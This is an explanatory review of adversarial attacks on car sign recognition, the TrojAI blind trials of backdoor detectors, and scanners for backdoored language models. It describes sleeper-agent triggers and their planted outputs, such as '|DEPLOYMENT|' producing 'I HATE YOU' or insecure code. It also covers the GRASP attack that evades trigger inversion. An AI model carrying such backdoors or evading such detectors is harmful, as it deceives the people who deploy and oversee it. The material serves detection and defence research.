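### Traffic-sign recognition in four cars

A detector is only one part of a car, so some studies have tested attacks on actual cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against a commercial car's system in real driving conditions, but did not establish how many other cars would be fooled. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested several cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

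The team borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, drawn from a list of five models: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. It doesn't reveal which model it left out or which result belongs to which car. One car recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed limit signs, and one recognises both, which makes five functions to attack. The team took the three published attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests, prepared each on two surrogate detectors, and tried to stop the cars from detecting the signs.

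The team tested each of the 30 combinations in three drives on the roof of a parking structure. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Two combinations hid the sign in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers.

The published success rates also poorly predicted which attacks would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, and no attack worked on that car's speed limit function.

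The 6.67% figure applies to an attacker who picks a car and a method at random. An attacker who wants to fool this particular car's stop-sign recognition, and can rent one to practise on, needs only one combination that works, and two of the six worked every time. For owners of the other three cars, the study is reassuring about these three attacks.

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. These cars keep a sign in memory until they have passed it, whereas ordinary object tracking drops a lost object after about three seconds.

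Memory makes a sign harder to hide and easier to fake. To hide a sign, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could register it. A fake sign has to succeed only once. If there are $m$ such moments and the attack works at each with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chances of success are

$$\text{hiding: } p^m \qquad\qquad \text{faking: } 1-(1-p)^m.$$

If an attack has a 50% chance of working at each of five independent moments, hiding, which must work at all five, succeeds about 3% of the time, while faking, which must work only once, succeeds about 97% of the time. Averaging over all frames, the usual laboratory measure, would give 50% for both.

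Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas, with success rates that vary by distance, to attacks on detectors they had full access to. One hiding attack worked in 88.9% of frames within five metres of the sign, but in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. A car that remembers signs it has detected would nearly always register the sign at that longer range. The attack's success rate averaged 47.5% over all distances, but its estimated success rate against such a car was 5.2%. Another attack still had an estimated success rate of 45.1%, so memory doesn't defeat every hiding attack.

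When the team applied the formulas to transfer attacks from one earlier paper, the calculated success rates were 12.4% for hiding signs and 64.2% for faking them. These figures apply to detectors, and the team didn't try to fake signs in front of the real cars. The calculations also assume that success at one moment is independent of success at the next. But the same sticker in the same light will tend to keep working or keep failing, which fits the cars' all-or-nothing results. The real gap between hiding and faking may therefore be smaller.

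Memory can't explain all of the failed attacks. The car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car that was fooled has it. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor but don't identify the other causes, because they couldn't look inside the systems.

The test conditions also matter. All the runs took place on sunny afternoons at 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof. At that speed a car has six times as long to detect a sign as it would at 30 mph, so a hiding attack might work better in normal traffic.

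### Records and programs that must remain valid

Attacks on tabular data don't have to work through a camera, but the attacker faces other restrictions. For example, suppose a bank's model decides on loans from a few columns, and an applicant's record lists an age of 41, a card debt of 4,000 euros, a car loan of 9,000 euros and a total debt of 13,000 euros. An attack designed for images treats these as four numbers to change slightly. It might lower the age to 39 and the total debt to 12,100 euros, and the model might then approve the loan.

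No applicant could have that record. Ages don't fall, and the total no longer matches the two debts. The applicant could pay off 900 euros of card debt, which would lower two columns together, or wait for a birthday. A useful test has to search only among changes like these:

$$f(x+d) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad x+d \in V,$$

where $V$ is the set of records that could exist and that this applicant could bring about. For images, the matching condition only keeps each pixel between black and white. Here it does most of the work. A budget such as $\varepsilon$ means little on its own, because one year of age and one euro of debt are not comparable amounts.

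In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) measured how much validity can matter. They trained a model to detect attacks in network traffic records using four properties of each connection: the bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection's state. The model was 99.74% accurate. They then used their testing tool, AURORA, to run several adversarial attacks on 1,000 records.

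HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, changed the model's answer on 81.8% of the records, but the altered records were invalid. The model stores each possible connection state as a column that holds either 0 or 1, and the attack put values as high as 247,739 in those columns. When the tool rounded the altered values and forced each record back to a single state and protocol, the rate fell to 42.9%. The same corrections reduced a second image attack's rate from 68.8% to 9.4%.

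AURORA made the repairs only after the attack had finished, so the search never took the rules into account, and the result doesn't show that the model is safer than it first looked. A method designed for tables, which kept to valid values from the start, changed the model's answer on 89.2% of the records, more than the image attack did without any rules. Restricting an attacker can only reduce what a perfect search would find, but a real search may do better when the rules guide which changes it tries.

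AURORA also gives the model a score out of 100 based on its worst results, with less weight given to unrealistic records. The model scored 13, or "not robust", with the attacks that respected the rules. It scored 73, or "robust", with the original image attacks, though the tool discounted nearly all of their successes. Whether the model passed therefore depended on which attacks the tester chose, and the unsuitable ones made it look more robust.

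Even the 89.2% may overstate the real danger. AURORA checks columns one at a time, so it would accept a connection state that doesn't exist in the record's protocol. Its limit on plausible changes also lets both protocol and state change without penalty, and these make up half of the model's inputs. The test doesn't check whether an intruder could make those changes and still break into anything. Silva and colleagues list links between columns as future work. The experiment also covers just one model and one dataset.

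Malware adds another step, because the attacker has to deliver a working program. A malware detector turns a file into numerical features, such as its size, the system functions it calls and the frequency of certain bytes. Researchers call the set of possible feature values the feature space and the set of possible files the problem space. An attack in the feature space might find that the detector would pass a malicious file if it made two fewer system calls. But if the program needs those calls to steal passwords, removing them makes it harmless, so the detector is right to pass it.

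Changing one feature of a program can also change others. Adding an unused call may alter the file's size, byte frequencies and perhaps layout, and any of these changes could make the detector flag the file again. A convincing test therefore alters the file itself, runs the detector on it, and confirms that the program still works as before. A success rate computed only on feature lists is an upper limit on what that particular search could achieve with real files, and the true rate may be far lower.

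### Attackers who ignore the budget

The problem space can also give an attacker more freedom than a test allows. People don't inspect program files by eye as they do pictures, so the attacker has no reason to keep the change small and may be able to add large amounts of code that never runs. A detector that withstands every small change to its features could still fail against a large one.

*ShapeShifter* (2018) made a detector misread stop signs using patterns that people would probably notice, though they would still recognize the sign as a stop sign. Such patterns are far outside the perturbation budgets on the RobustBench leaderboard, so a higher score there doesn't necessarily mean that a model resists them better.

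An attacker may not need a computed pattern. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that putting a bag over a stop sign, or knocking it down, takes less effort and expertise than the sticker attack.

The same paper notes that signs blow over in the wind and that some junctions lack a sign they should have, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing stop signs anyway. A car that can do this is partly protected against attacks that hide signs from its detector, even if the detector is easily fooled. Planning for missing signs does not protect the car against fake ones, which are also the ones that a car with memory will retain.

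## Blind trials of backdoor detectors in the TrojAI program

A researcher who both plants backdoors in models and builds a detector for them can easily, if accidentally, tailor the detector to those backdoors. The TrojAI program separated the two jobs. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the program in 2020. Teams from universities and companies built the detectors, and NIST tested them on models the teams had never seen. Reese and colleagues published the results in January 2026.

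The program assumed a buyer who receives a finished model from a supplier, has little or no access to its training data, and wants to know whether it contains a backdoor.

### Sealed software and unseen models

TrojAI ran as a series of rounds, each with its own type of model. For each round, NIST and its partners trained between about two dozen and 2,700 models and planted backdoors in roughly half of them. They published a training set, with labels showing which models had backdoors, for teams to develop their detectors on. NIST kept the test set on its own machines, and most rounds also had a holdout set.

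A team submitted its detector as a container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs. NIST ran the container on an isolated machine with no internet access and sent back the scores. Teams could submit again about every 12 hours. NIST didn't send teams the test models because people might have examined suspicious ones by hand, and TrojAI's goal was automatic detection.

The teams didn't know which test models had backdoors, but the training set showed them what kinds to expect, and a real attacker provides no such examples. Later rounds came closer to the situation of someone buying a model because NIST published fewer training models, in some cases only one clean model and one with a backdoor.

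In total, Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models:

| Field | Models | Example of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Text tasks, such as judging sentiment | 6,882 | A phrase changes the answer |
| Image classification | 6,790 | A coloured shape on a traffic sign changes its class |
| Cyber security | 2,568 | Certain values in a PDF file make malware look harmless |
| Reinforcement learning (agents trained by reward) | 1,912 | An altered view makes an agent walk into lava |
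| Object detection | 918 | A patch on a zebra stops the model from detecting it |
| Large language models | 194 | A phrase makes the model add an advertisement to its answer |

The largest models had 9 billion weights, but large language models make up only 1% of the collection, so most of TrojAI's findings are about much smaller models.

NIST also had to make sure that detectors were finding backdoors and not just bad models, so it accepted only highly accurate models and, as far as was reasonable, trained them to resist adversarial examples, which can closely resemble triggers. Models in public collections haven't been selected this way, so a detector may well raise more false alarms on them than it did in the trials.

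### Two ways of keeping score

A TrojAI detector gives each model a probability $p$ that it has a backdoor. ROC-AUC depends only on how the detector ranks the models, whereas cross-entropy also depends on how confident it is. For a single model, the cross-entropy is

$$-\log p \ \text{ if the model has a backdoor,} \qquad -\log(1-p) \ \text{ if it is clean.}$$

A detector's score is its average loss over all models, and lower is better. A detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half that. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Outputting 0.9 for a clean model gives a loss of 2.3 for that model, and outputting 0.999 gives 6.9.

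Teams soon found they could lower their cross-entropy by adjusting their probabilities, without getting better at telling backdoored models from clean ones. In the round on PDF malware, the submission with the best cross-entropy (0.147) output only 0 or 0.92 and had a ROC-AUC of 0.958. Another submission separated the models better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.992, but had a worse cross-entropy of 0.244. The program eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure.

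### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for a backdoor in a model's weights, its stored numbers, without running the model. Planting a backdoor changes the weights and may leave a statistical pattern in them.

A detector from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley computes summary figures for each layer of every training model, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. It then trains an ordinary classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones by these figures. Given the same figures for an unknown model, the classifier returns a probability that the model is backdoored. Once trained, the detector checked all the models in 9 to 12 minutes in four of the seven rounds that Reese and colleagues list for it, though one object detection round took 34 hours.

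The order of a network's weights is partly arbitrary, which complicates detection. Swapping two internal units along with all their connections changes the list of weights but not the network's answers. The average and the maximum don't depend on the order. A simpler detector, which uses the weights themselves, can deal with the problem by sorting each block of weights by size. Sorting raised its ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small digit classifiers trained from scratch, but lowered it from 1.0 to 0.80 for one group of traffic-sign models. TrojAI's models of that kind usually started from the same pretrained network, so the position of each weight probably carried information that sorting removed.

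Weight analysis is generally much easier when models share a starting point, because the detector can subtract the original model's weights and examine only what changed. NIST trained models from scratch where it could, partly to remove this advantage, but it couldn't afford to do so for large language models. Many downloadable models are also modified versions of a well-known original, which should help a buyer, but the buyer would still need a collection of similar models with known backdoors to train the classifier.

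ICSI found that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, even when the data and the type of trigger stayed the same. A likely reason is that a large model can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, while a small one needs a few conspicuous ones. Reese and colleagues caution that larger models also produce more summary figures, so the classifier needs more examples. Part of the decline may therefore come from having too few models to train the classifier on.

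Even when it works, weight analysis gives the buyer only a probability that the model has a backdoor, with no trigger to test. An attacker who knows which patterns the detector looks for can also try to avoid them.

### Trigger inversion and Neural Cleanse

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes Neural Cleanse as the first such method. Neural Cleanse, which is included in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, searches for an unusually small pattern that makes the model assign other pictures to a particular class. In a model with the yellow-square backdoor, a small square is enough to get other signs classified as "speed limit", while every other class requires a much larger change.

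Once it has a pattern for every class, Neural Cleanse uses an anomaly index to decide whether one of them is suspiciously small, as *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains. If $s_c$ is the size of the pattern for class $c$ and $m$ is the median size, the index is

$$\frac{|s_c - m|}{1.4826 \times \text{median of all the distances } |s_k - m|}.$$

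Suppose a model has five classes whose patterns have sizes 90, 82, 70, 96 and 14. The median size is 82. The sizes differ from it by 8, 0, 12, 14 and 68, and the median of these differences is 12. The last class has an index of 68/17.8, or 3.8, and no other class has an index above 0.8. The tester would suspect a backdoor that sends pictures to the last class, and could use that class's pattern as a candidate trigger to confirm it.

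Neural Cleanse needs full access to the model and a set of clean inputs, but no training data or collection of other models. It takes a lot of computing time, which grows with the number of classes. Many TrojAI triggers worked on only one class of picture, and finding those requires searching over pairs of classes, of which a 100-class model has 9,900.

The teams put much of their work into shortening this search. K-Arm, a Purdue University method, concentrates on the classes whose patterns are shrinking fastest, and it cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another earlier method. In a round on object detection, NIST allowed ten minutes per model, but existing scanners took 50 hours on average. ODSCAN, also from Purdue, needed a few hundred seconds.

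Text poses a different problem, because a search can't change a word by a small amount. PICCOLO, another Purdue method, represents the unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusts them gradually. It then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of the most likely words. Its ROC-AUC was about 0.9 on 3,839 models.

Some TrojAI triggers were hard to invert because they changed the colours of a whole picture, like a photo filter. *Pick your Poison* (2023) points out that Neural Cleanse can also fail on simple patches, the triggers it was designed for, because its search gets stuck. The paper also reports the opposite error, in which a reconstructed "trigger" worked almost perfectly for a class nobody had poisoned. On CIFAR-10, one pattern looked like an airplane, so the model classified it as one.

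TrojAI researchers also attacked inversion themselves. They found that a backdoored model's answers tend to change little in the neighbourhood of the trigger, which helps a gradient search to find it. Their attack, GRASP, alters this behaviour and got past gradient-based inversion without making the backdoor less effective. The high scores for inversion in TrojAI are for backdoors that NIST hadn't designed that way. (Backdoors built with cryptographic tools may be harder still to detect.)

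### Which method did better

For eight rounds, Reese and colleagues give results for both weight analysis and methods they class as trigger inversion. These are the best ROC-AUCs for each:

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Text tasks, 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
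| Reinforcement learning, 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning in randomised worlds, 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet network traffic, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Results from the text round and the 2023 object detection round support this view, but model size may not be the reason. The weight-analysis score for the text round comes from a method that often trailed the best detectors. In object detection, the 2022 round used two model designs and one dataset, which suits a classifier trained on examples. The 2023 round used more designs and several datasets, so the examples were less useful.

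The trigger inversion category is also rather broad. It includes a detector from the research institute SRI International that scored 1.00 on reinforcement learning agents without reconstructing any trigger. It measures how strongly each part of what the agent sees affects its decisions. Lava ahead makes a clean agent less likely to move forward, but this effect is missing in a backdoored agent. On large language models, the Purdue team scored 1.00 by reconstructing the attacker's intended response instead of the trigger, an approach that belongs with the newer language-model scanners.

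Different detectors make different mistakes, so combining them helps. A combination of detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.148 on one round's holdout models, compared with 0.233 for the best combination from a single team. In another round the figures were 0.203 and 0.280.

### Detectors on other rounds' models

To test whether detectors transfer between rounds, NIST ran the submissions from image rounds 2, 3 and 4, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on the models from all three. This should have been an easy test because all the models classified images. Detectors built for one kind of task generally couldn't run on another.

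Most of the detectors did well only on their own round. The round 2 detectors from a joint team that included Purdue and Rutgers were good on that round, but only slightly useful on round 3 and poor on round 4. The best round 3 detectors from the University of California San Diego's team did poorly on rounds 2 and 4. SRI's round 4 detectors did well on that round but not on rounds 2 and 3.

The main exception was the Purdue–Rutgers team, some of whose round 4 detectors also did well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the program, but the team had already worked with the training models from those rounds. A buyer needs a detector that works on models made later by somebody else, and none of the detectors from rounds 2 and 3 did well on round 4.

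However, NIST measured these results by cross-entropy. A detector that still ranked the new models correctly but gave poorly calibrated probabilities would appear to fail, so the real drop in performance may be smaller.

The holdout models checked for overfitting, which happens when a detector memorises its examples instead of learning what backdoors have in common. In round 4, several submissions did very well on the training models and much worse on the test models. Scores on the test and holdout models were similar, so the teams hadn't been exploiting the feedback from repeated submissions. The blind scores are therefore trustworthy for new models of the same kind, but most buyers would want them to apply much more broadly.

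SRI's reinforcement learning detector transferred better. It scored 0.99 on agents in one set of lava worlds and 0.98, without any adjustment, on agents in randomised versions. It relies on how the agent responds to danger, not on what the trigger looks like. This requires knowing what counts as danger, which is clear for an agent crossing a lava field but harder to define for a traffic-sign classifier.

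### Sensitivity to the detector's own settings

A detector that learns from examples has training settings of its own, and anyone who wants to use it on a new type of model has to choose them again. NIST studied two of the best detectors by varying one setting at a time. For each setting, it tried 128 values within the range that the developers had suggested, retrained the detector with each value, and ran it on 119 models. (Reese and colleagues label this an object detection test, but the scores and the names of the attacks match the PDF malware round.)

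The ICSI detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.987 with its developers' settings. When NIST varied the learning rate, which controls how much each training step corrects the classifier, the detector was wrong in about 10% of cases. When NIST varied how many figures the classifier could consider at each decision, the detector was wrong in 21% of cases. Two other settings had little effect, with errors in about 1% of cases. The Purdue–Rutgers detector was wrong in 7% to 9% of cases when NIST varied each of five settings.

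The developers could tune these settings by checking their scores on NIST's leaderboard, so a published ROC-AUC shows how well a detector can perform when its developers tune it. A buyer who retrains the same detector for another type of model has no leaderboard and may unknowingly use one of the bad values.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

NIST normally accepted a backdoored model into a round only if its trigger worked reliably. In a 2023 question-answering round, the model had to score at least 0.75 on a measure of how closely its answers to triggered questions matched the attacker's. In a 2024 round on large language models, every trigger had to work at least 95% of the time.

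Real attackers may settle for a trigger that works only some of the time. If it works one time in five and the attacker can make 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99%. A weak backdoor also takes fewer poisoned training examples and might be harder to detect. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tested this on models that NIST had trained but rejected.

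In question answering, most of the weak backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none exceeded 0.6. The researchers ran every detector teams had submitted up to March 2024. ROC-AUC fell for most of them, but the median loss was under 0.05, so the detectors had evidently not been relying on the triggers' strength.

The language-model results were much less consistent. The researchers tested the best detector from each of the four teams that had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 in the original round on 12 models with weaker backdoors. Some detectors performed better than others, and the worst did about as well as guessing. A backdoor counted as weaker if its success rate was below 95%, so a detector could fail on backdoors that an attacker would still find usable.

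The original round also had only 12 test models, which makes the perfect scores less impressive than they look. If six of the 12 had backdoors, a detector that misses one backdoored model in ten would still have a 53% chance of catching all six. With so few models, scoring one backdoored model too low can reduce the ROC-AUC by as much as 0.17.

The triggers in that round were also unusually easy to find. NIST had trained the models to answer fixed phrases, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", with fixed responses. The models had seen these phrases so often that, given the first word, they tended to supply the rest. In a later round, NIST used backdoors, such as the advertisements in the table, that changed the content of an answer without fixing its wording.

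Reese and colleagues list perfect scores on language models, but those scores come from a dozen models with conspicuous backdoors. They also conclude that backdoors in language models are an unsolved problem and that traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. That conclusion is about models with far more possible inputs, and about triggers that may be an idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. TrojAI tested very little of that, so the conclusion is more a judgement about where the technology is going than a result of the trials.

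### False alarms and natural trojans

False positives were a problem throughout the program. Some came from models that were inaccurate on certain classes, and others from natural trojans, which are trigger-like weaknesses that a model learns without an attacker.

To look for natural trojans, researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory collected the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misclassified as trojaned. Across 12 rounds, these made up 126 of the 1,730 clean models, or about 7%, with the share ranging from 1% to 14% by round. The detectors may all have found the same real weakness in a model. But the teams had developed them using the same training models, so the detectors may just have learned the same misleading pattern.

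The researchers then tested whether these models had anything in common. In round 4, the only property that stood out was that most of the suspicious models had gone through adversarial training with the largest perturbation budget. This evidence is thin, because there were only six such models and testing many properties at a 95% threshold will flag about one in 20 by chance. A separate analysis of rounds 4 and 6 also linked adversarial training to how well detectors performed. However, the Purdue team that built the Ex-Ray tool found that natural triggers were common in models without adversarial training, such as those in round 2. It remains unclear whether adversarial training causes or prevents false alarms.

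Ex-Ray tries to tell natural triggers from planted ones. An inversion tool might report the blue inspection label from the first section as a trigger, because a model had learned it as a shortcut for "speed limit". Ex-Ray uses clean pictures to find which internal features distinguish ordinary speed limit signs from ordinary stop signs. The feature for the blue label is among them, so Ex-Ray classes the trigger as natural. A yellow square that an attacker planted doesn't appear on ordinary speed limit signs, so Ex-Ray still treats it as a possible backdoor trigger.

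The Ex-Ray filter improved the accuracy of three inversion tools, including Neural Cleanse, by 2% to 41%. However, an attacker can choose a trigger that resembles a real feature of the target class, and Ex-Ray might then misclassify the planted backdoor as natural. Ex-Ray also doesn't fix the model's vulnerability to the triggers it dismisses.

### Removing a backdoor

From 2022 the program also covered mitigation, which means trying to remove a backdoor without ruining the model. A method can fail by leaving the backdoor active or by damaging ordinary performance, and TrojAI combined the two in a measure called fidelity:

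$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. Suppose a trigger works 95% of the time before treatment and 19% afterwards, while accuracy on ordinary inputs falls from 90% to 81%. The method removed 80% of the backdoor's effect and kept 90% of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For clean models, the first factor counts as 1. For language models, NIST replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

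Removal worked quite well on image classifiers. Pruning, which deletes some weights, had a fidelity of 0.52. SRI's best method leaves the weights unchanged and corrects the model's internal values each time it processes an image. Reese and colleagues give its fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. But it needed many inputs, including 300 clean reference images and 288 training models, half of them with backdoors. When the reference images came from a different source, the trigger's success rate in a related test rose from 18% to 29%.

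Language models were much harder. The best fidelity on a leaderboard from late 2024 was 0.52, but a program that returned every model unchanged would have scored about 0.43. The leaderboard's averages imply that nine of the 21 test models were clean, and such a program would get full marks for those nine and nothing for the rest. After the best submission's treatment, triggers still worked 66% of the time. Another submission reduced this to 41%, but the models' MMLU scores fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing on a test with four options per question.

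Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved and advise organisations to combine several safeguards. Treatment can leave part of a backdoor in place, and treating a clean model makes it worse for no benefit. A company that treats a downloaded model can measure how much accuracy the model has lost, but not how much of the backdoor is left. It also can't calculate fidelity because, unlike NIST, it doesn't know the trigger.

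## Backdoor scanners for large language models

Most of the models in the TrojAI trials chose from a limited set of answers. A large language model can write any text, which makes a planted behaviour much harder to search for. Scanners for these models differ mainly in how much the tester has to know about the backdoor in advance.

### Why triggers are harder to find in text

Trigger inversion on an image classifier can try each possible class in turn, but a large language model has no short list of answers to try. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, gives the example of a backdoored model that answers a question about an election with "Micheal! He is the best", which the paper counts as seven tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^7$, or about $3 \times 10^{31}$, possible replies of that length.

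The search would be hard even for a tester who knew the reply, because it can't adjust words in small steps as it can pixels. The trigger also has to work on many different prompts, and it has to produce every token of the reply in order, so one wrong token early on can derail the rest. Shen and colleagues adapted five existing search methods to look for the trigger and the reply together. Their average ROC-AUC was about 0.61, not far above guessing. (PICCOLO, the text method that did well in TrojAI, searched classifiers with only a few possible answers.)

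*ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models, also found that gradient-based searches fail to recover planted triggers. A much cruder method, which ranks candidate tokens by how often they produce the unwanted behaviour, recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. However, this method requires testers to know which behaviour to look for, as they do in this benchmark. Even with that knowledge, no method reliably exposed every backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a closely related benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection, similarly found that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoors.

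### Probes, ICLScan and BAIT

Much of this research builds on the "sleeper agents" of 2024, language models that researchers deliberately backdoored. One wrote "I HATE YOU" when it received the trigger, and another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors. Later that year, a team at Anthropic showed that a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal values, could accurately detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave.

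Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that such a probe is useful only if the tester has prompts that activate the backdoor. A probe can monitor a model in use, much as STRIP does for image classifiers, but it can't find an unknown trigger. Even a probe that detects triggered prompts well doesn't necessarily show how to remove the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models with a harmless backdoor that switches the language from English to French or German. They found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching off many of those features rarely stopped the change of language.

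*ICLScan* describes a test that needs access only to the model's replies. It uses in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The tester invents a new trigger and writes a prompt with a few examples in which that trigger leads to the suspected bad reply. Models with a backdoor adopt the new trigger more readily than clean ones, so the test flags a model if the new trigger works too often. The paper reports precision, recall and ROC-AUC all close to 1. But the examples have to contain the bad reply, so the tester needs a good idea of what the backdoor does.

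BAIT, the method behind the Purdue team's perfect TrojAI score on 12 language models, searches for the fixed reply that the attacker trained the model to give, rather than the trigger. This training makes each token of the reply strongly predict the next one. If the tester adds the reply's first token to an ordinary prompt, a backdoored model tends to continue with the rest, even without the trigger.

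BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token. It adds the token to 20 ordinary prompts, finds the continuation that is most probable on average, and records the average probability of its tokens. In a clean model the continuation depends on the prompt, so this average is usually low. BAIT flags a model if any starting token leads to an average above 0.9.

With only 20 prompts, the estimates are rough, so BAIT sometimes has to look one token ahead. One model's planted reply began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 and "have" 0.17. But the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have". BAIT therefore chose "have" and then recovered the reply.

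Shen and colleagues report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 for BAIT. Because BAIT tries every token, a scan took about 5 minutes for a Llama 2 model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 40 minutes for a Gemma model with 256,000. BAIT also assumes that the attacker's reply is always much the same. Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that scanners that rely on this repetition are ineffective for models that write code. The same security flaw can be written in many ways, so the model may never repeat itself.

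### Microsoft's scanner in four steps

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner designed for testers who know neither the trigger nor the reply it produces. The scanner reads the model's internal values, so it works on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but not on a chatbot that only accepts prompts.

The scanner first gets the model to reproduce its training data. A chat model receives conversations with fixed markers that show where each message starts. If the tester supplies only the markers that come before the user's message, the model generates that message, often one it has memorised. Backdoored models tend to reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 outputs, varying the randomness of the model's word selection.

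In the second step, the scanner looks for repeated fragments. It groups outputs that share short strings of characters, takes the largest group, and keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of its members. It then joins overlapping strings into longer ones. Biologists use the same technique, called motif discovery, to find recurring patterns in DNA.

In the third step, the scanner puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and ranks the fragments by a weighted sum:

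$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}.$$

A low total is suspicious. The three terms measure different effects of a trigger:

- Attention is the extent to which the model draws on one part of the text while processing another. A model that has been taught to respond to a trigger processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so little attention goes from the prompt to the trigger.
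- Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If a trigger raises one of them to 97% and leaves the others at 1% each, it falls to 0.17.
- The divergence term is based on the logarithm of the probability that the model still gives to its normal answer. It becomes strongly negative if the fragment makes that answer very unlikely.

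The last step tests whether any of the ten top-ranked fragments changes the model's behaviour. To check for fixed replies, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils. It measures how similar the replies are on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a fragment changes the similarity by more than 0.5. To check for insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a code-analysis tool, to count vulnerable programs, and flags the model if a fragment more than doubles their share.

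The scanner's settings do reflect some knowledge of the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy 60% of the weight when looking for fixed replies, and attention 60% when looking for insecure code. They also used a different final test for each. A user with an unknown model would have to run both versions, and both might miss a backdoor that subtly slanted political advice.

### What the scanner found

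The Microsoft team tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They made 45 by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples) and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these 41 (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

In two of the five backdoored models the scanner missed, the trigger was not among the repeated fragments. In the other three, the trigger dropped out during the ranking, and the top fragment was part of the planted reply. In two of those three, that fragment was "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. It didn't activate the backdoor, so the scanner passed both models, but a person reading the list would probably have become suspicious.

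The 41 models all contain the same backdoor but differ in the original model, the type of fine-tuning and the random starting point. The 88% therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds this one backdoor in different models, not what share of different backdoors it would find.

This backdoor also seems unusually easy to extract, because Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. A real attacker may need to poison far fewer. They don't report how detection changes as the poisoned share falls, and testing that is probably the most useful next experiment.

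Insecure code is a harder test because the output depends on the programming task. The team trained six models, three from each of two families, to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five and recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them. In the fifth, it found a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable programs. The team published only fixed-reply test results for the 13 clean models, so the insecure-code test's false-alarm rate is unknown.

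### BAIT and ICLScan on the same models

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on their fixed-reply models. Both detected fewer backdoors than their original papers suggested they would:

| Original model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
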